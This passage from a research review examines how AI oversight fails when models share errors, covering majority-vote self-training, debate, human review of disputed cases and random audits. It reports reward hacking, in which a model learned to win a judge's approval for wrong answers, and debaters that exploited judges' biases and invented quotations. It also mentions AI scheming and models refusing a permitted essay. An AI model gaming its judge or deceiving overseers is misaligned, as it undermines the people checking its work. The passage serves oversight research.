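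Lock-in fits the same account. Hwang and colleagues mostly trained on one question at a time, so labels from other questions couldn't offset a wrong one. When they trained one model on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect majority votes to do worst when a model is trained on the same questions repeatedly, or when its errors come from a widespread misconception.

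The starting model also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority-vote reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The researchers then trained the base version of that model further on mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with full written reasoning and correct final answers. After this preparation, majority-vote reward improved its accuracy. Preparing it with only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Much of the outside knowledge therefore entered before the self-training began.

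### What a little outside data changes

A small labelled set can prevent collapse without being used for training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used it only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on that set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests. The model's own reward could not have been used to decide when to stop, because it rose during the collapse.

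Two of their other remedies don't need true answers. In the first, they trained on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. It worked because the selection left out the harder problems, and agreement was a good guide to correctness on the easier ones. In the second, they took all the labels from the original model, which kept training stable and performed about as well as updating the labels. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model delivered much less of the correct update than current labels did, even though they were almost as accurate. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the model learns.

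Yu and colleagues added human data to self-play. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers taken from the web. The Challenger receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the Solver trains on a mixture of human and synthetic questions. The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
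|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, R-Few's larger model matched a system trained on all of it. The smaller model closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and full supervision. R-Few also kept the length and variety of its questions stable. R-Few differs from R-Zero in other ways too, including a warm-up stage for the Challenger, so the human examples may not account for the whole gain.

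*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes another system that combines a small labelled set with self-training. Over three rounds, the agreement among its samples and the accuracy of its labels both rose, even as it moved to harder questions. R-Zero's accuracy fell, but this result shows that self-generated labels do not have to get worse.

The outside information can come from sources other than people. SPICE, a self-play system that Yu and colleagues included for comparison, takes both its questions and their answers from documents. It averaged 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, both above R-Zero. Absolute Zero, which checks its answers by running code, scored below R-Zero with both models, at 46.9 and 52.8. Its tasks are limited to programming, and reliable labels in that one field did not make up for the narrower range of questions. In a related result, when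 Yu and colleagues gave R-Few human examples from one subject at a time, the examples tended to help most with questions in that subject.

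## Does debate expose errors that models would otherwise share?

Comparing answers cannot reveal an error that every model makes, because comparison doesn't make any model look for errors. Debate might reveal one, since it can reward one model for finding fault with another's answer. However, researchers use "debate" for two procedures, and only one includes this reward.

### Two procedures with one name

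*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. The method has five steps.

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
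5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each model better at winning.

In a debate, only the two models' rewards have to be opposed. The models may give the same answer, although experimenters often assign them different answers, so that one model has to defend a false answer.

Ideally, the exchange narrows a large dispute to a point that the judge can check. In the earlier task of counting 100-bit primes, one model, Alice, would split her total between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. After about 100 rounds, the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. This spares the judge the full count, but Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round.

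The verdicts serve as training labels. Because people cannot judge every debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts. The transcript also helps a human reviewer find a specific disputed claim.

In multi-agent debate, models exchange answers to improve them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers from the previous round and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote. The procedure has no judge and no rewards for objecting. It produces one answer, which a developer could use as a training label, and perhaps some remaining disagreements to send to a reviewer.

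### What an opponent can add

Suppose Alice and Bob would both say that 29 days separate 1 February and 1 March 1900, because 1900 is divisible by four. A system that compares their answers finds no disagreement and accepts 29. In a debate, Bob earns a reward only if Alice's answer fails, so training encourages him to look for a mistake. He points out that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The judge looks up the rule, finds that February 1900 had 28 days, and rules against Alice.

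Now suppose that neither model has learned the exception for century years. Bob can challenge only what he doubts, so he argues that the count should include both end dates. The judge correctly rejects this objection and keeps 29 as the answer. The label is still wrong, but it may seem more trustworthy because it survived a challenge.

Debate can also fail when Bob does know the exception, if the judge firmly believes that every fourth year is a leap year and sides with Alice. The share of shared errors that debate exposes is therefore

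P(opponent finds the flaw) × P(judge accepts the objection, given that the opponent found it)

In an earlier example, two models agreed on 728 questions and were wrong on 48 of them. If the opponent finds the flaw in 60% of the wrong answers and the judge accepts 80% of those objections, debate exposes about 23 of the 48 errors. But the opponent also earns rewards for defeating correct answers. If the judge wrongly accepts an objection to 5% of the 680 correct answers, debate rejects 34 of them. Using the verdicts as labels would mislabel 59 questions, more than the 48 errors from accepting every agreed answer. Using them to choose cases for review would give a person 57 answers, about 40% of them wrong, compared with 6.6% in a random sample of agreed answers.

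Debate cannot expose a confident error that all the models share if the developer starts debates only where the models' outputs already seem uncertain. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes an earlier system that limits debates in this way to save computation.

### Discussion compared with a simple vote

Choi and colleagues tested whether multi-agent debate improves on a majority vote over the first-round answers. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single model, 73.8% for the best of nine debate set-ups and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote's whole lead over the best debate set-up with Qwen came from two sets of arithmetic problems. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen's scores with the two methods were within about three points.

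Choi and colleagues also explain why discussion might add so little. In their mathematical model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round,

new weight of an answer = old weight + number of copies that gave it

Suppose five copies of a model each give the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one a weight of 7, so each has a 30% chance of being right. After they share their answers, each copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. On average, 1.5 of the five answers are right, so the right answer's expected share of the weight becomes (3 + 1.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 30%. Discussion can move any one run towards or away from the right answer, but average accuracy stays the same. A majority vote of the five would be right only 16% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer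 is more common.

This proof assumes that the copies count one another's answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it does not rule out that a good argument could help. But in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. It improved substantially when the researchers preserved every correct answer as soon as a copy produced it, reaching 82.9% with Qwen after five rounds. Preserving correct answers required knowing which ones were right, and it could not help on a question that no copy ever answered correctly.

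Other comparisons had similar results. *Statistical Scouting* reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), adding models raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion lowered it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with models that revised their own answers in isolation. On a set of hard exam questions, isolated revision did at least as well as debate for all three models tested. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that when computing budgets are equal, either method can do better, depending on the size of the budget.

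Discussion can also remove a disagreement that a reviewer could have used. Suppose two models answer 29 and a third answers 28. A rule based on disagreement would send the question to a person, but if the third model changes its answer to 29 during the discussion, nobody reviews it. The risk is realistic. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which multi-agent debate often converged on the majority opinion even when that opinion was a common misconception. A developer who wants to find disputed items should therefore use the answers from before the discussion.

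### Experiments with a judge

The first test of judged debate used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a dishonest one, each committed to a label in advance, took turns choosing the pixels. A search algorithm with full access to the judge played both debaters, so the experiment approximated ideal play.

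Later experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others found smaller gains when the judge had all the information. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, since a model free to choose its answer would defend fewer wrong ones.

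#### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate changes minds in experiments with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about an unfamiliar technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

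Results for AI judges varied. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add.

One debater had to defend the true statement in every debate, so this experiment tests how well judges decide, but it can't show how often both debaters would have accepted the false statement if they had been free to choose. Even with one side defending the truth, 42% of the human verdicts after debate were wrong.

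#### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to testing the opponent's effect. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy in which the model defended its own answer without a critic. The table shows the gain from adding a critic, on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

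| Debater | Judge | Gain (points) | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge kept checking the work. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of verifying it. These conditions closely match the two factors in the formula, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

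Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. A developer who needs labels could therefore use one independent critique instead of a full debate. However, when critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions, which means they shared the solver's errors. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. The critics were not specially trained to oppose the solver, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding them for winning would have led them to find more of these errors.

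#### Training the opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train with that reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and Bob, who wrote critiques of them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

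Without Bob, Alice learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that imitated the judge or Bob. The judge's verdicts and Alice's answers both became less accurate. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

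This is the best evidence that opposing rewards can overcome shared errors, because Alice and Bob had the same weights and therefore the same knowledge. Kenton and colleagues also tried simply showing the judge two of the model's solutions side by side, but this did worse, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution. They did not count how many of Alice's errors Bob would have made himself, so the size of the effect on shared errors is unknown.

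Persuading the judge seems to have been harder than finding the flaw. In a separate test, the model learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

A less adversarial procedure may also resolve disputes better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were more accurate with a collaborative method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. But resolving disagreements cannot help when both models start with the same wrong answer.

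### When the judge has the blind spot

Debaters tend to find a judge's systematic errors, since exploiting them is an easy way to win. In the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread over many digits, but the dishonest debater's successes clustered on a few. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Kenton and colleagues saw a similar effect with text. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. With an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal from Alice made the verdicts more reliable.

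Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject any argument against something they already believe, and suggested remedies such as using several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this concern by instructing some AI judges to hold a false belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved the most, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges may partly have been playing the role they were given, so natural misconceptions could be easier to correct.

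When most of a panel's Claude Sonnet 4 judges held the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help. Letting the judges talk to each other could make the result worse. In panels of seven identical judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Agreement did hide errors in this study, but the researchers had planted the errors, and the judges, not the debaters, shared the false belief.

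Human panels did better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it.

Geoffrey Irving later argued that a better debate format may not be enough, because even evaluating every branch of an argument in full, without the shortcuts that debate provides, can give the wrong result if people's judgments are biased in a consistent direction. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses changes to the debate format that would partly reduce the problem.

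### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent loses if it can't find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

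Suppose Alice defends a piece of software with a 100-step argument in which every step is necessary and one is false. If Bob has to guess which step to challenge, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob could assign 99% to each of 100 steps. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Yet if the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so her argument would no longer support its conclusion.

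Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this procedure.

- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.
- An honest prover can win if the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The stability condition would also exclude a correct argument that needs all of its 100 steps. Alice would do better to argue from many tests, so that her argument still holds if a few of them are unreliable.

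The procedure therefore helps when the debaters are uncertain. In the leap-year example, if Bob were sure that every fourth year is a leap year, he would give Alice's false premise a probability near 100%, and it would pass. The proof also assumes that the human judgments at the end of the debate are correct, so it does not protect against an error that the human shares.

### Adding up correlated evidence

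Many important questions depend on a large body of evidence, and no single step settles them. *AI safety via debate* suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only points stated with too much confidence. This deals with each piece of evidence separately but leaves open how to combine them.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that current debate methods do not solve the problem of shared errors. It gives the example of an AI system that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers all depend on the same assumption, they provide much less support than ten independent papers would.

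Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 20% and each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.024%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability stays at 20%. The overall probability is then about 0.9 × 0.024% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, which is roughly 80 times as high as it would be if the papers were independent.

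Debates about the ten papers could each reach the right verdict without revealing this. An opponent that noticed the common assumption could win by pointing it out, but models with the same weights and training data may all take it for granted. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, as the three models in an earlier example did.

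Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an AI system to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate system would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would measure how much information they preserve. People would then have fewer correlations to assess. But the new studies could preserve an assumption shared across the original research and still score well, because the original conclusions depend on it too.

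## How well does disagreement choose what humans should review?

When people can check only a fraction of a model's work, they often have several models judge each case. They accept the verdict if the models agree and send disputed cases to a person. *Peerify* (2026) used this method to label claims from scientific peer reviews. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled 800 claims and, in one part of the benchmark, agreed on 480. A person settled the other 320, seeing both labels in random order without knowing which model gave each. The procedure did not require anyone to review the 480 claims on which the models agreed.

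Two numbers describe how well such a rule works:

precision = faulty cases sent to a person / all cases sent to a person

recall = faulty cases sent to a person / all faulty cases

Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and it may also dull their attention. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem that auditors find it hard to stay alert when nearly everything they see is fine. Low recall leaves faults in place. (Coverage, as defined earlier, is the recall for the errors of the more accurate of two models.)

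Reviewers can calculate precision from the cases they receive, but recall also depends on errors in the cases nobody reviewed. For example, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had experts adjudicate sections of medical text. In 95% of these sections, annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Most of the sections contained an error, so precision was above 50%, but this doesn't show how many errors were in the sections where the annotators and GPT-5 all agreed.

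Some projects do check cases on which the models agree. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people independently reviewed a sample of reasoning traces on which two language models had agreed. The two people placed the errors at the same steps over 95% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' agreement is reliable, but the figure measures only how often the people agreed with each other. Estimating recall requires the rate at which they contradicted the models.

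The two measures are linked by

recall = share of cases sent × (fault rate among cases sent / fault rate among all cases)

If disputed cases are five times as likely as average to be faulty, but only 6% of cases are disputed, a person who reviews only the disputed cases will see 30% of the faults.

### Failures to follow a specification

A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to find where these documents are contradictory or vague. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had three models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board,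 with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers also generated versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. Removing refusals and incomplete outputs left more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For every scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated classifier placed each answer on that scale. The disagreement score is

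disagreement = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models compared. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so this threshold guarantees that at least two answers are 3 points apart. If five models score 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 on one of the values, the disagreement is 1.96 and the scenario qualifies. If all five score 5 on one value and 1 on the other, the disagreement is 0, whether or not the specification allows that answer.

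Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if at least two of the three rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios from each group.

| OpenAI models' answers | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the 5 OpenAI models |
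|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The precision of selecting by disagreement depends on what counts as a fault. At least one answer fails in 82% of the scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, but every model fails in only 5.1% of them. That 5.1% is still 4.6 times the rate in random scenarios.

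Recall looks much worse. The set with high disagreement among OpenAI models contains 26,295 scenarios, so a rate of 5.1% implies about 1,300 in which all five models fail. A rate of 1.1% across the whole pool of 410,000 implies about 4,500. On these figures, reviewing the entire high-disagreement set would uncover about 30% of the joint failures. This calculation is rough, and Zhang and colleagues do not make it. They removed near-duplicates from the high-disagreement set, keeping the more disputed of similar scenarios, but not from the pool, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The 1.1% also rests on only about 11 joint failures, so sampling error in that number alone could put recall anywhere from 17% to 60%.

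In one of the failures without disagreement, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The paper counts this as a violation because the specification says that no topic is off limits and that models should present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The verdict is debatable because the specification also calls for factual accuracy, but a rule based on disagreement would not have selected the case for human review.

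The failure rates also depend on the three judges. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of answers, while the other two each found fault with about 36%. In the most disputed scenarios, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by a majority vote of the judges, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. One judge, o3, was also one of the models tested.

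Errors that the judges share would not show up in these comparisons. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such errors for newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error correlation of 0.56, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

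Low recall matters little for the study's purpose. Someone revising a specification needs good examples of where it fails, and disagreement supplies thousands. But a safety reviewer who has to catch the failures also needs the ones that disagreement misses.

### Shortening a benchmark

Items on which models agree also matter little for ranking models. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) cut benchmarks down to the 100 items on which several hundred existing models disagreed most. A new model answers only those items, and a predictor trained on the existing models estimates the new model's score on the full benchmark from its pattern of answers.

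On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the estimates were off by an average of 1.07 percentage points, and the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.987. With 100 random questions and the same kind of predictor, the average error was 1.81 points and the correlation was 0.933. Using a model's accuracy on 100 random questions as the estimate gave an error of 3.45 points and a correlation of 0.916. Choosing by disagreement helped, though much of the reduction in error came from the predictor. The predictor was trained on older models and tested on newer ones, as it would be in practice.

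The paper also proves that disputed items are informative. Suppose someone picks one of the existing models at random and sees its answer to an item. If no two models have the same overall score, the information this answer gives about the model's overall score equals the item's BALD score, the measure of disagreement from active learning.

An item that every model gets wrong lowers every score by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. Suppose all models are right on 700 of 1,000 questions, all give the same wrong answer on 50, and disagree on the other 250. If one model gets 150 of those right and another gets 200, the second leads by 50 questions with or without the other 750. But if the 50 questions are about drug doses, a hospital needs to know about them most, and a test made of disputed items leaves them out. The predictor can still estimate how many questions a model gets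 wrong in total, because it learned from models with known scores, but the hospital cannot tell from that total that all the models recommend the same wrong dose.

The omission can also affect ranking once models improve. If a new model correctly answers questions that all the old ones missed, the shortened test lacks the questions that would separate it from them. In one experiment, Rubinstein and colleagues built the test from the weaker half of their models and used it on the top 30%. The rank correlation fell to 0.892, only slightly above the 0.874 for random questions. They consider such a large gap between old and new models unrealistic.

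### Errors among the accepted cases

Measuring recall directly requires someone to examine cases that passed, as Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) did in *SynthAVE* for a dataset of 12,726 products at Amazon. A program had written product descriptions, each with a value for one attribute, such as colour, and labelled each value as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. Seven language models, each with three different prompts, then voted on the label. The majority contradicted the program on 1,416 products. Experts reviewed these and found that the original label was wrong on 946. The other 11,310 labels passed without this review.

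An expert then checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Weighting this sample to represent all the accepted labels gives an error rate of 2.37%, or about 268 wrong labels that the procedure missed. Precision was 946/1,416, or 67%, and recall was 946/(946 + 268), or about 78%. Given the audit's uncertainty, recall could be roughly 69% to 88%. The paper reports a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 95.2% for detecting bad labels, but these figures do not follow from the counts and presumably use another definition. None of the 100 audited labels with a unanimous vote was wrong, although a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of 1% or 2%.

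This is a good result for judges that were far from independent. Their error correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes. The procedure probably did well because, besides comparing the judges with one another, it compared their majority with a label that the program had assigned when it created the example. An error that all the judges shared could therefore still cause a dispute. Each judge also saw the complete product text.

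*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) describes a less favourable case. Four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for loan conditions with a numerical limit, such as a cap on debt relative to earnings. All four read the same passages, which keyword rules had selected and which typically covered 12% of a document. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed 138 of 140 cases in which all four models had found a limit. But an estimated 5% of the reports in which all four had found no limit contained one. The four models therefore wrongly agreed that there was no limit in about one in eight of the reports that had one.

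Gun traced all 16 missed limits in the sample to rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which kinds of clause the prompt told them to record. None of the limits was missed because the models overlooked a clause in front of them. A more varied panel would not have helped, because the errors came from the models' shared set-up rather than from similar training.

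Changing one of these rules confirms that disagreement reveals little about them. When Gun also counted limits in contracts attached to the reports, the share of reports flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The change also reduced the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s by about two fifths, so the choice of rule affected a result a researcher might publish.

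Nobody reviewed the disputed reports in this study, but Gun identified specific errors that a review limited to disputes would have missed. Language models supplied the reference answers, so the count could omit errors that they share with the four models. The 5% estimate also falls to about 1% if only the plainest type of loan condition counts.

### What people add

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is more likely than the models to be right about it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking model with access to a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid samples that matched the majority. Crowd workers also judged every sentence, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if people had decided only the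 cases where the model's confidence was below a given level.

At the best threshold, people reviewed 280 sentences. The model was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% with the model alone to 89.3%. The 280 sentences included about 111 of the model's roughly 236 errors, so precision was 40% and recall was 47%. People also made mistakes, including on sentences the model had got right, so total errors fell by only about 30.

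| Study | Cases flagged | Faults among flagged cases (precision) | Faults among all cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all five models fail | 6% | 5.1% | 1.1% | about 30% |
| Jain and colleagues | 15% | 40% | 12% | 47% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 11% | 67% | 9.5% | about 78% |

Showing people the search results and quotations that the model had collected, but not its verdict, raised the accuracy of their majority vote on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and overall accuracy to 91.3%. About three quarters of the remaining errors were in cases the model had been confident about, which reviewers never saw. Sending those cases to the same people would have lowered accuracy, since the published figures imply that the model was right on 92% of them and the unassisted majority on 82%. Reviewers of cases where the model's outputs agree therefore need more skill, time or evidence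 than these crowd workers had.

The form of help also mattered. People who saw the model's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than people without help on the sentences the model had got wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, made no significant difference. In a later round with more practised raters, even the quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

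People add information that the model lacks. On the 280 sentences, individuals working without help were right 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. The correlation between their errors and the model's was only about 0.1, well below what is typical for pairs of language models. However, the answer key came from careful human raters, so any mistakes they shared with the crowd workers or the model would not be counted as errors. AISI warns that human judges can also introduce systematic errors through prior beliefs, limited attention or moral blind spots.

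There is also evidence that people can correct errors on which language models agree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three ordinary language models 84 cases on which Decider, a model that gives verdicts without written reasoning, had made confident errors. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Twelve of the cases concerned medical answers. Physicians had been unanimous on all twelve, so a doctor would probably have caught those errors on review. Human raters were unanimous on only five of the other 72, and many of those "errors" may be matters of judgement.

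A stronger model is not a substitute for such a reviewer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap model, JEV, to decide cases when it was confident and passed the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons of two responses, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. But across 3,744 judgements in which JEV was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. Accepting JEV's judgements would leave about 200 errors unexamined, and letting GPT-6 decide all these cases instead would leave about as many. JEV's confidence also predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one.

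The benefit of human review shrinks when people are much weaker than the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with crowd workers on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between the model and the workers reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

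People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy to about 78%. People could therefore correct roughly 29% of the model's errors. They would have corrected half if human errors had been independent of the model's. The implied correlation between human and model errors is about 0.29, partly because some questions were hard for everyone. Domain experts might do better than these crowd workers, especially on the science questions.

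Routing failed most clearly on the three deception datasets, which include conversations where an AI system may be pursuing a hidden aim. On two of these, people's errors overlapped less with the model's than on other datasets. For instance, people noticed manipulation that the model missed, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. But the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its 20 samples both had an AUROC of about 0.5, so choosing cases for human review at random would have worked as well.

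## What finds the errors that agreement hides?

The most direct way to learn how often models are wrong when they agree is to check a random sample of the answers they agree on. With a fixed number of checks, this leaves fewer for disputed answers, where errors are easier to find, so developers need to know what the random checks add.

### Random audits

Suppose a developer has 10,000 machine-labelled items and can pay people to review 1,000 of them. The models disagree about 1,000 items, and 400 of those labels are wrong. They agree on the other 9,000, and 270 of those labels (3%) are wrong, but the developer doesn't know this.

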